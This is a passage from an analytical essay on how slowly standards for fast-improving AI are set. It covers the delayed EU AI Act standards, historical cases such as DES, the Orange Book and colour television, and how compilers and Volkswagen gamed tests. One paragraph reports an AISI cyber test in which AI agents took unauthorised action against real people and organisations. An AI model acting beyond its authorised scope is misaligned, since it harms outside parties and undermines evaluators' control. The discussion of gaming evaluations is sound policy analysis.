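A delay of eight months matters more in a technology that improves quickly. If a measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, its growth while a standard is on the way is:

growth = 2^(standards lag ÷ doubling time)

The standards lag is the time between the decision to write a standard and its use in practice. If capability doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold during a 36-month lag.

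| Standards lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 4-fold | 16-fold | 64-fold |
| 36 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |

With a four-month doubling time, shortening a committee's work from 36 months to 18 reduces the growth in the meantime from 512-fold to 23-fold.

The best-known doubling time for AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it put the doubling time at a little over four months for models released since 2023. Over a 36-month lag, the task length would grow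 35-fold at the slower rate and about 330-fold at the faster one.

These figures measure task length, not how dangerous a model is or how much of a standard is out of date. METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, which much real work lacks. A model that succeeds half the time may still be too unreliable to use unsupervised.

Whether growth makes a standard obsolete depends on what the standard requires. A rule that a company must keep records of what its system does can still make sense after a 64-fold increase, but a test can become outdated much faster. Suppose a committee designs a test of dangerous abilities when the best models can complete 15-minute tasks, and the hardest task in the test takes a person eight hours. The models reach eight-hour tasks after five doublings, which take 20 months at a four-month doubling time and 35 months at a seven-month one. Either way, they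 reach the test's limit before a three-year process ends.

### The EU's late standards

In May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final AI Act, the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver standards to support it (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, presentation, 2025). The standards were to cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and record-keeping.

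In February 2025, two months before the deadline, European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and the Commission moved it to August 2026. The first high-risk rules were due to apply that same month, so companies would have had no time to prepare even if the committee had met the new date.

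In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC acted to speed up the work of the committee, JTC 21. They asked it to form a small group of experts already active in its work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if its public enquiry went well. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

Several members of the committee objected that a smaller drafting circle and fewer steps would weaken consensus and could seriously harm standardisation, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see the drafts and that anyone could still comment in the public enquiry. But if a standard skipped the formal vote, the committee would deal with the enquiry comments only in the next edition. A mistake spotted during the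 enquiry could then remain in a standard that gives companies a legal presumption of conformity.

The shortcuts were not enough to keep the August 2026 date. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the high-risk rules would apply only once standards and other support were available. The proposal included final dates in case that took too long. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, so companies know when the rules start and nobody can move that date by slowing the committee down.

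| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives the late standards as the reason and adds that national authorities were not ready. Politics also played a part. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026), a law firm's account, mentions considerable geopolitical pressure on the EU to regulate technology companies less.

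By July 2026, the standards had reached very different stages, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported.

| Subject | Position on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Approved in a formal vote and awaiting publication |
| Taxonomy | In public consultation until 16 July |
| Cybersecurity | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Risk management | In public consultation until 30 July |
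| Logging | In public consultation until 20 August |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished, comments under review before another vote |
| Bias | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| Data quality | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

A 12-week consultation that starts in September cannot end before late November, so the committee had almost no time left in 2026 to finish the last two standards.

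EN 18286 took effect in October 2026, 41 months after the original request. If capability doubles every six months, it grows 114-fold in that time. That growth matters less for EN 18286 than it would for most of the other standards, because a company can use the same system of responsibilities and records for a much more capable model. It affects a cybersecurity standard more, since new models can bring new kinds of attack.

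### What caused the delay

The delay was partly due to the original timetable. It allowed 23 months for work that usually takes ISO about three years, and the committee did not have the final text of the law for more than half of those 23 months. At ISO's usual pace, a project that began in May 2023 would have finished in May 2026. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 that July, 15 months after the EU's deadline but only two months behind that pace. The remaining standards are further behind, so the timetable does not explain the whole delay.

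The committee's work was harder because it had to write standards for every kind of high-risk system, and the right test often depends on the use. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows this for robustness, a system's ability to keep performing well when conditions change. A filter that chooses videos for children should avoid letting harmful ones through, even if it also blocks some good ones. A shop may accept false alarms from a system that detects shoplifters if it catches most thieves. The two systems need to keep different aspects of their performance stable, so a standard that covers both tends to be vague. The paper finds that the planned standards did not yet give enough detail and recommends adding separate standards for particular fields.

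Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, also points to novelty, since the EU asked for standards in areas that had no established good practice. The order in which the drafts progressed fits this explanation. The standard on quality management, where companies in many industries have decades of experience, came first, while those on bias and data quality were among the last. Even for quality management, the committee could not just reuse ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission judged unsuitable because its idea of risk and its overall purpose differ from the Act's. But standards on familiar subjects can also take a long time. Smith notes that the revision of the European cement standard has been going on for more than a decade.

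Staffing was another difficulty. ETUC reported that more than 160 people attended the committee's meeting in May 2025, and according to the presentation to the Council, many of the experts were new to writing standards. ANEC (2025), a European consumer organisation that takes part in the work, blamed inefficient management, poor understanding of how to draft standards, and "obfuscation". ANEC saw the process from the inside, but it was also arguing against postponing the law at the time, and bad management would justify a postponement less than a hard technical problem would.

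The evidence on industry influence is poor. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee. The Commission answered with a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. It also argued that the work needs industry's technical knowledge. But the Commission has no official figures, and the membership list does not show who employs each expert. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay several people to work on a draft for years, while a small charity may struggle to send one person to meetings.

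Simcoe's results make it plausible that commercial interests slowed JTC 21, but nobody can repeat his test there without knowing whom the committee's members represent. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make standard-setting more transparent (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

### The case against waiting for standards

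ANEC argued that the EU should have kept its original dates. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company can comply with the Act without them. The Act already sets out what companies have to do, and businesses are used to following laws while the standards are still being written. AI systems can already harm people. ANEC also warned that a postponement would show that slow technical work can hold up the EU's political decisions.

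The other side's best argument is that some of the Act's requirements are hard to apply on their own. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness without specifying how to measure either or what result is good enough. A company could spend heavily on tests and still not know whether an authority would accept them. The Commission could have filled the gap with its own technical rules, called common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to write any at that stage. It was considering guidance instead.

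ANEC's case is therefore stronger for some duties than for others, although the EU postponed them together. A company can start keeping records, writing documentation or assigning someone to oversee a system without a harmonised standard, but it has more reason to wait for one before choosing a robustness test.

The postponement will exempt some systems even after the new dates. The Act's high-risk requirements generally do not apply to a system that was already on the market when they took effect, unless its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling standalone hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version after the December deadline without meeting the requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale.

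## When to fix a standard in a technology that is still improving

A committee can fix a standard too early and lock in whatever people happen to know at the time. But the longer it waits, the more people buy equipment and form habits that the standard will have to change.

The internet has suffered from both problems. In 1981, its engineers gave each address 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. That seemed enough for a research network of a few hundred computers. Ten years later, *Towards the Future Internet Architecture* (Clark, Chapin and colleagues) reported increasing strain on the basic design, mostly from the network's growth. Engineers published a replacement with 128-bit addresses in the 1990s, but by then the old addresses were in wide use. Roughly three decades later, only about half of Google's users connected through the new system.

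The table shows the trade-off in an invented example. Errors cost 80 if the committee fixes the standard at once, and that cost halves with each year the committee spends learning. Converting existing users costs 5 at the start and doubles every year as their number grows. The last column adds 15 for each year of delay, to account for the harm a safety standard would have prevented.

| Year the committee fixes the standard | Cost of errors | Cost of conversion | Total | Total with harm |
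|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 5 | 85 | 85 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 95 |
| 4 | 5 | 80 | 85 | 145 |

Without the harm, the best time is year 2. With it, the committee should act in year 1 and accept more errors.

Faster progress doesn't necessarily make the result worse. If we leave the harm aside and conversion costs quadruple every year while errors shrink to a quarter, the lowest total is still 40, but it comes after one year. If conversion costs quadruple every year but learning stays at its old pace, the lowest total rises to 60. In both cases, a committee that takes three years ends up with a total above 320.

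A lot therefore depends on whether people learn to make AI safe as quickly as they adopt it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, and concluded that adoption is getting further ahead of security. As they disclose, several authors work for companies that sell AI security services, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

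### The gap between research and investment

David Clark, lead author of the 1991 document on the internet's design, drew the timing problem as two humps on a graph, a burst of research after a discovery and then a burst of investment once companies see money in it. He advised writing the standard in the dip between them, because earlier nobody understands the subject well enough, and later companies have invested in their own designs and ignore the standards committee. Clark used the phrase "the apocalypse of the two elephants" for the case where the second hump arrives before the first has passed, which leaves no gap for writing the standard.

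ISO's own networking standards, known as OSI, came too late in this sense. ISO began work on them in the late 1970s, but by the time products were ready, universities and companies were already using the internet's protocols, and most stayed with them.

Frontier AI as a whole has no dip between research and investment. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres while researchers still disagree about how to test the models that run in them. If Clark's account applied to AI unchanged, there would be no right time to set a standard.

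But AI covers many subjects, and some have settled sooner than others. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* describes one that settled and then became unsettled again. Researchers had good methods for reducing bias in systems that sort people into groups, such as a program that picks job applicants for interview, and a committee could write those methods down. Large language models then arrived. They produce text, and fairness is much harder to define for a paragraph than for the allocation of job interviews. Many of the existing standards may not apply to these models.

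Existing investment also hinders some standards more than others. A company that has built its products around one interface will oppose a standard that requires another, but it can change a safety test without rebuilding anything. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded are harder to bring under a later standard, because anyone with a copy can keep running it whatever the standard requires. Waiting therefore does more harm for a standard on releasing model weights than for one on testing.

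Clark has since compared AI with the internet in an interview (Woods, 2026, *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI*). Clark doubts that AI will tip towards a single winner as social networks did, because people lose nothing by using different chatbots from one another. If Clark is right, a late standard would face less resistance in AI than the economics of networks suggests. Clark also thinks regulators turned to the internet too late and knew too little about it, and that this is why governments are acting on AI within a few years.

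### American colour television

In 1950, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had to choose a system for colour television. CBS had one that worked well. It sent red, green and blue images in quick succession, and a spinning disc of filters in the set turned them into a colour picture. But existing black-and-white sets could not show these broadcasts, even in black and white, without an adapter. RCA's rival system worked with existing sets, but its colours were poor in demonstrations.

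The FCC knew that every new black-and-white set made the CBS system harder to introduce. In September 1950, it offered to delay its decision if manufacturers would build new sets that could also show CBS's colour broadcasts in black and white. Too few agreed, and the FCC had no power over the design of sets, so in October it chose CBS.

RCA sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in May 1951. CBS began regular colour broadcasts in June. By then far more homes had television.

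| Start of year | US homes with television |
|---|---|
| 1950 | about 4 million |
| 1951 | about 10 million |
| 1952 | about 15 million |
| 1953 | about 20 million |
| 1954 | about 26 million |

A station that showed an hour of CBS colour lost nearly all its viewers for that hour, along with the advertising money. The more black-and-white sets people owned, the more the station lost. Viewers had little reason to buy a colour set because stations showed so little in colour. CBS also depended on manufacturers, which were selling black-and-white sets as fast as they could make them, and most refused to build sets or adapters for its system.

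In October 1951, the government asked CBS to stop making colour sets in order to save materials for the Korean War, and CBS stopped its colour broadcasts too. Meanwhile an industry committee finished a compatible system, based largely on RCA's work. CBS gave up in March 1953, and in December the FCC adopted the compatible system.

The war complicates the case. The suspension gave CBS's rivals time to catch up when CBS might have been building an audience. But CBS had sold very few colour sets before the suspension, so its prospects were already bad. The compatible system had its own drawback because its colours tended to drift. West German engineers largely corrected this fault in the system they introduced in 1967, but American stations were still using the 1953 system in 2009.

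### Settled questions and new ones

A committee may not have to settle everything at once. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards and concluded that formal bodies should deal with "trailing-edge" issues, which people already understand well. They recommend leaving "leading-edge" issues to faster organisations, such as the government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, an industry group that writes tests for AI.

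A manufacturer can build and test a shipping container from the standard alone, but Roberts and Ziosi argue that a standard on testing AI models can't include that much detail, because the best tests change before the committee has finished. The interviewees said ISO takes 18 to 36 months to develop a standard. ISO has quicker routes, including one in which an outside group submits a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi judge even these too slow for AI, and they worry that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get the standards they want.

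Under their plan, an ISO standard might require a developer to test each model for dangerous abilities, and a safety institute would publish the current tests. The institute could then change a test without reopening the standard. Fort also saw a role for the institutes in writing standards for frontier AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes combining formal risk standards with the safety policies that frontier developers have written for themselves. The formal standards have well-developed terms and methods but mostly predate general-purpose AI.

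Peter Cihon, who wrote an early report on AI standards in 2019, later pointed out that standards rarely influence the leaders. They take practices the leaders have already developed and spread them to everyone else, which raises the minimum.

A standard that only spreads the leading developers' practices would do nothing about a danger that those developers don't know how to handle. This is a serious problem if the worst dangers appear in their models first. In November 2026, British MPs warned in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

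Even a standard that only raises the minimum has to be set quickly. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyberattack abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap is typical, a standard that takes 18 months to copy the leaders' precautions will reach the followers about a year after they gain the same abilities.

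Roberts and Ziosi have a good answer to who should write the newest tests, but less to offer on how to make developers use them. They accept that companies need outside pressure to follow standards against harm. This is one reason they want to keep the formal bodies, whose standards governments can build into law. But their proposal leaves the most urgent questions to organisations that usually can't compel anyone. Their case study is also about fairness, and they don't claim that it represents all of AI. Biased decisions happen often enough for researchers to study them and improve their methods, which isn't possible with catastrophes.

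### Certifying a draft

Using a standard before it is finished can save time. The IEEE, an engineering association that writes the standards behind Wi-Fi, began work on a faster version called 802.11n in 2003. By 2006, manufacturers were selling products based on an early draft, and products from different makers often worked badly together. In June 2007, the Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade group that tests products and licenses the Wi-Fi logo, began certifying equipment against the second draft. The final standard, which the IEEE approved in September 2009, remained compatible with the certified products, so buyers could get compatible equipment two years sooner than if certification had waited.

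Testing whether products work together is an important part of a standard. ACM Queue's *Time and Place for Standards* contrasts the internet's main protocols, which were useless unless different products worked together, with the database language SQL and the operating-system standard Posix. SQL and Posix made no provision for such testing, and the article dismisses them as little more than items on a checklist.

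Certifying products against a draft standard can go wrong in two ways. If the committee changes the draft substantially, early buyers are stuck with products that don't follow the final version. If it avoids changes to protect those buyers, it may keep a mistake. Many manufacturers sat on the 802.11n committee and did not want to make their own products obsolete. A mistake in an AI safety standard could leave a dangerous ability untested, which is worse than the loss of speed that a mistake in a Wi-Fi standard might cause.

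### Planning the replacement

A standards body can also accept that its standard will become obsolete and prepare a replacement. In 1977, the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to protect sensitive but unclassified information, and planned to review it every five years. DES scrambled data with a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. That year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day.

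The reviews took place, but the government kept renewing DES. NIST did not announce a search for a successor until January 1997. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. NIST issued its new standard, AES, in November 2001.

The search succeeded. NIST invited designs from anyone, and cryptographers from many countries spent years trying to break the 15 candidates. Two Belgians designed the winner. AES keys have at least 128 bits, 72 more than DES keys, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. If attackers' computing power doubles every 18 months, they will need another 108 years to make up for the 72 extra bits.

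DES shows that a review date does little good if no replacement is ready. Old equipment then delayed the switch further. Banks and others kept using Triple DES, a stopgap that applies DES three times, and NIST allowed it for new encryption until the end of 2023.

The designers of AES could also estimate how much safety margin they needed, because they knew roughly how fast computers were improving. This is harder with AI. AISI found that the length of cyberattack tasks models could complete was doubling every few months. The doubling then sped up, and recent models did better than expected from the earlier trend, so a safety margin based on that trend would have run out early.

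### Releases on a schedule

The group that writes mobile phone standards, 3GPP, publishes them in numbered releases. Each release has a date after which members can only correct errors, and features that aren't ready wait for the next release. Release 15, the first for 5G, came out in stages. The first stage, in December 2017, let operators add 5G radio to their existing 4G networks. A version that could run without 4G followed six months later. Release 16 came in 2020, Release 17 in 2022 and Release 18 in 2024.

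Regular releases can shorten a committee's arguments, because a member that loses one can try again in two years. In the earlier example of two firms with rival proposals, the average standoff would shrink from about ten months to five if the prospect of another release halved what each firm gained from winning.

But members can keep putting off the hardest questions, and a safety requirement that nobody makes money from is easy to postpone. Old releases also stay in use. Many phones still connect to 2G networks, which don't have to prove to the phone that they are genuine. Criminals have used fake 2G masts to send scam messages to phones that have much better security on newer networks.

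### Setting a target and leaving the method open

A standard lasts longer if it sets a result and lets companies choose how to reach it. For more than 40 years, American rules required sealed headlights, in which the bulb, reflector and lens were a single unit. European drivers could buy cars with better, replaceable bulbs long before the United States allowed them in 1983.

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by about 90% within five or six years but did not specify how. Most American manufacturers used catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust after it leaves the engine. Honda redesigned the engine and met the 1975 limits without a converter, which it would have had no reason to attempt if the law had required converters.

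Carmakers also said the targets were impossible, and the government postponed the deadlines several times. A target is useful only if someone can measure the result, and even then a company may cheat, as Volkswagen did decades later. AI developers could have a target such as "the model must not help a beginner make a biological weapon". This would let them use any safeguard that works, but nobody can measure that help as directly as a laboratory measures exhaust gases.

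### Targets that follow the best performer

In a fast-moving industry, even a demanding target soon becomes easy. Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, deals with this by repeatedly resetting its efficiency targets. Officials find the most efficient model on sale in a category, allow for expected improvements and set a target some years ahead. Each manufacturer's average must reach it by then, so a company can still sell some less efficient models. Officials then find the new most efficient model and set the next target.

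Air conditioners became about 68% more efficient between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than officials had expected. Refrigerators improved by 55% between 1998 and 2004, against an expected 31%. These figures don't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway, and a target that companies beat so easily may have been too low. Japan also had to replace its refrigerator test in 2006, because refrigerators used much more electricity in people's homes than in the test.

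If the leader's best result becomes mandatory for everyone, including itself, the leader has a reason to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. But a leader that can meet a strict target cheaply may welcome it because it raises rivals' costs. The programme also works only if the leader is worth copying. The most efficient refrigerator is a sensible model for other refrigerators, but even the most careful AI developer may not be careful enough.

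*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have a regulator set AI safety standards that reflect current best practice and never fall below a level already set. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on lowering standards would stop companies from lobbying to weaken them, but it could also preserve bad advice. For example, many organisations used to make people change their passwords regularly, until NIST advised against it in 2017 because people responded by choosing weaker ones. ARI's rule would have to protect the level of safety while letting the regulator drop a practice that turned out not to help.

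### Britain's plan for best practice first

On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a plan much like the one Roberts and Ziosi recommend. AISI proposes to work with developers to establish best practice, which could later inform formal standards. It says that rapid progress has outpaced several methods for managing risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their systems. AISI does not want to make the practices compulsory.

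It might be wise to wait before writing a formal standard. Evaluators usually limit how much computing power an AI agent can use in a test. In 2026, AISI showed that raising this limit changes how capable the agent appears and how fast the best models seem to be improving. If a committee had set a limit before then, it could have written a misleading measurement into the standard.

During another AISI test, a routine test of cyberattack abilities, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations over a sustained period. The institute tightened its security and said more work remained. A standard that copied AISI's precautions from before the incident would have included their weaknesses. But the incident also shows the danger of waiting. The agents acted during a test, so a standard that took effect only when a company released a product would not have covered them.

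Best practice can also go a long time without becoming a formal standard. In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described nine kinds of precaution, including model testing and security controls, and the government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies. Three years later, formal standards are still only a possibility. Informal international work has not been quick either. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance document from a network of ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. The document came about 20 months after the network first met in November 2024, which is slightly longer than ISO's shortest timetable, though the network also did other work in that time, such as joint tests of AI agents.

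The plan's main weakness is that AISI still depends on the goodwill of the companies it advises. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute's early access to new models has been under threat. If a developer stops cooperating, the institute loses its influence over that company and the evidence it needs to keep its advice current.

AISI could publish its practices in dated editions, as 3GPP does, and start work on each new edition before the current one fails, which the US government did not do with DES. A formal standard could then require developers to follow the latest edition. That would keep the standard current, but it would also let AISI change companies' obligations without going back to the committee, and companies that had agreed to one edition might object to the next.

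### NIST's early drafts

NIST is trying to speed up the formal process with its "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025. Its staff collect ideas from the public, write a preliminary text and offer it to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects were documentation for AI models and datasets, and methods of testing AI. People who can't spend years in committee meetings can comment early. Roberts and Ziosi want standards bodies to make more use of such drafts, although some of the campaigners they interviewed doubted that anyone without a full place on the committee would have much influence.

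A good first draft can save only part of the time needed to produce a standard. Even if nobody asked for major changes, ISO would still need about a year for its votes, one round of committee comments and publication. Companies may also hold back their objections until the draft reaches the committee, where they have a vote.

NIST has an advantage over a company that offers its own draft because it has no product to favour. It could therefore be the kind of neutral party that Farrell and Simcoe found helpful in a deadlock. A public draft is also available to everyone at once, so a developer can begin using it while the committee is still working, much as manufacturers did with 802.11n. Unlike the Wi-Fi manufacturers, though, a developer that follows a zero draft has no certificate to show its customers.

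## How tests used as standards wear out and are gamed

A standard set at the right time still needs a test that separates good products from bad ones. A test can stop doing this if products improve until all of them pass, or if makers learn to pass it without improving anything else. Other parts of the computer industry had both problems long before AI developers did.

### The parts of an evaluation standard

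An evaluation standard needs a property to measure, a procedure that others can repeat, a passing threshold and a tester that buyers have reason to trust. The European standard for cycle helmets has all four. A laboratory straps the helmet to a dummy head, drops it onto a flat anvil at about 5.4 metres per second and measures the deceleration, which must stay below 250 times the acceleration due to gravity. This standard has needed only modest revisions since 1997 because helmets change slowly and heads don't change, but a test of an AI model's hacking ability becomes outdated sooner.

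| Part | Cycle helmet | Hacking test for an AI model | Effect of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Protection in a fall | Skill at breaking into networks | Models gain harmful skills that nobody listed |
| Procedure | A drop at a fixed speed | Practice networks, with set tools and time | With better tools, the same model does more than its old result suggests |
| Threshold | 250 times gravity | Failure to break into the hardest network | Every new model breaks in, so the test no longer ranks them |
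| Tester | An accredited laboratory | A government institute or specialist company | Few people outside the developers understand the newest models |

The property a test is meant to measure can be hard to measure even when products don't change. The National Research Council's 1991 study of computer security, *Computers at Risk*, distinguished a product's security functions, such as a password check, from assurance, an evaluator's confidence that the functions work. Evaluators could see the functions, but they could not test a complex system exhaustively, so they judged assurance by indirect signs such as the maker's documents and working methods. Two identical products could therefore get different ratings if one maker kept better records.

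AI evaluators have the same difficulty. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. By the statistical rule of three, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. This estimate also assumes that real users make the same kinds of requests as the testers.

### The Orange Book

In August 1983, the US Defense Department published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating the security of computer systems. The armed forces wanted to keep secret files on computers that people without clearance also used. Earlier projects had paid contractors to build secure systems. The Orange Book instead offered ratings to commercial products, from D for minimal protection through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, which required a formally verified design. A centre at the National Security Agency evaluated the products.

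The centre's staff expected manufacturers to earn a C2 rating quickly and then move up. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that evaluators completed only 24 evaluations between 1984 and 1991, or three a year, and some of those were for new versions of products they had already rated.

Part of the trouble was that people read the criteria differently. An early draft named IBM's RACF, a security product for mainframes, as a candidate for C2. RACF got only C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not ensure that a new file was free of data left over from a deleted one. Manufacturers and evaluators also argued over which parts of a system counted as "named objects" that needed access controls. Their online forum collected more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators began to require detailed design documents even for the lower ratings, so manufacturers hired people to write documents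 that their own engineers didn't use. Lipner, who had reviewed the Orange Book before publication, thinks many of these disputes arose because its authors had worked together for years and shared an understanding that the evaluators lacked.

Evaluation was also slow. The National Research Council complained that evaluation could not start until a product was finished, which delayed the sale of rated systems. In a later case, Microsoft began selling Windows NT 4.0 in August 1996, but the product did not receive a C2 rating until the end of 1999, about two months before its successor, Windows 2000, went on sale.

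The Council proposed that independent experts review a product's design early and that evaluators then learn from flaws reported in use. Products would reach customers sooner, and evaluators could deal with new versions more easily. But the first customers would use a product whose flaws nobody had yet found.

Government pressure increased the number of ratings. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations rose from six in 1992 to 17 in 1994. But hardly anyone wanted the higher ratings, because they required strict controls on the flow of classified information. These controls were useless to commercial customers and made some military systems almost unusable.

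By the end of the 1990s, independent researchers were finding security flaws in commercial products, and rated products did no better under attack than unrated ones. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book. In 2014, its US office concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good, but notes that most major manufacturers added the basic controls that C2 required, which some might have done anyway.

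### The queue for cryptographic certificates

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Accredited private laboratories test each module, and officials from NIST and its Canadian partner review the results before issuing a certificate. Federal agencies have to use certified modules, and NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as unprotected. Companies that sell modules to the government therefore have to wait for certification.

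The maintainers of OpenSSL, a free encryption library used across the internet, released version 3.1.2 in August 2023. It was certified 19 months later, in March 2025, the same week they stopped supporting the 3.1 series. Users could combine the certified module with newer versions of the rest of the library, which reduced the harm from the delay. But if someone finds a flaw in a certified module, an agency may have to choose between keeping the flawed version and running a corrected one that isn't certified. NIST has a faster review for security fixes, but it still takes time.

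A queue can become long even when reviewers nearly keep up. Suppose laboratories submit 50 reports a month and officials can review 45. After three years, 180 reports are waiting, and a new one must wait four months for review. In 2024, NIST tried to reduce its queue by doing a lighter review and issuing interim certificates that last two years instead of the usual five. An AI testing body would face a harder problem, because developers release new models every few months and may change existing ones in between.

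The long FIPS 140 evaluation process did not always catch serious faults. In 2009, researchers found the same fatal flaw in many encrypted USB drives that had all passed it, according to Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations*. Software on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive the same unlocking signal every time, so an attacker could send that signal without knowing the password. NIST said the fault appeared to lie in that software, outside the module it had certified. The certificate was accurate, but customers could easily misread it as covering the whole drive.

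### How compilers beat a processor benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium of computer companies, released its first set of processor tests in October 1989. Buyers had been comparing workstations using figures that manufacturers calculated in different ways. SPEC chose ten programs, most of them in everyday use, and timed each against an older computer. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten results, which is the tenth root of their product.

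One of the ten, matrix300, was a small program that multiplied large tables of numbers. *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (Case, 1992) described how a tool called KAP reorganised the calculation to reuse data already in the processor's fast memory. This could raise the matrix300 result fivefold or more. A fivefold gain on one of the ten programs raises the overall score by about 17% (the tenth root of 5 is about 1.17), even if the other nine run no faster.

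Case regarded the technique as a real advance that would help many programs. But matrix300 did little except the kind of calculation that the technique sped up, so the score exaggerated the benefit. IBM also had a compiler, the software that turns code into processor instructions, that could produce very high results on two of the tests. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, explains that the compiler used special settings for matrix300 and a similar program, but not for the other eight programs.

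SPEC replaced the tests in January 1992, 27 months after releasing them. The new suites had 20 programs in total and left out matrix300. The programs also read their input from separate files, because a compiler could use numbers written into a program to work out much of the answer before timing began. On the new floating-point tests, which measure calculation with decimals, one IBM workstation scored 40% lower than on the old ones, and a Sun workstation scored 17% lower.

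Many manufacturers kept quoting their old scores from SPEC's 1989 processor tests because those scores were higher. SPEC has considered the 1989 tests obsolete since June 1993 and has replaced its main processor tests several times since then. It now requires a "base" score, for which manufacturers must use the same settings across programs in the same language.

SPEC's efforts did not stop compiler writers from gaming its benchmarks. Mashey (1995) warned in *Re: gcc as benchmark?* that benchmarks degrade despite their designers' best efforts because compiler writers work frantically to crack them. In 2024, SPEC disqualified more than 2,600 published results because an Intel compiler contained an optimization based on advance knowledge of one test program. SPEC's approach still worked better than the Orange Book's because its members competed with one another, which gave each a reason to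 expose a rival's trick, and because they could replace a worn-out test without waiting for a government.

### Cars that recognised the test

IBM's compiler settings raised a test result above ordinary performance. Volkswagen's software instead made its cars perform worse in ordinary driving than in the laboratory test. The cars' computers detected the test from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, since in the laboratory the wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers.

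The official test could not reveal this, even when a laboratory followed it carefully. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but the cars still exceeded the limit on the road. The company admitted the deception only after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat the test.

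Manufacturers can also exploit a test without breaking the law. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that new European cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in official tests in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. The test rules allowed favourable conditions that are rare in everyday driving, and manufacturers got better at using them. From 2017, the EU added emissions tests on public roads, which are less repeatable than laboratory tests but much harder for a car's software to detect.

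### How quickly AI benchmarks wear out

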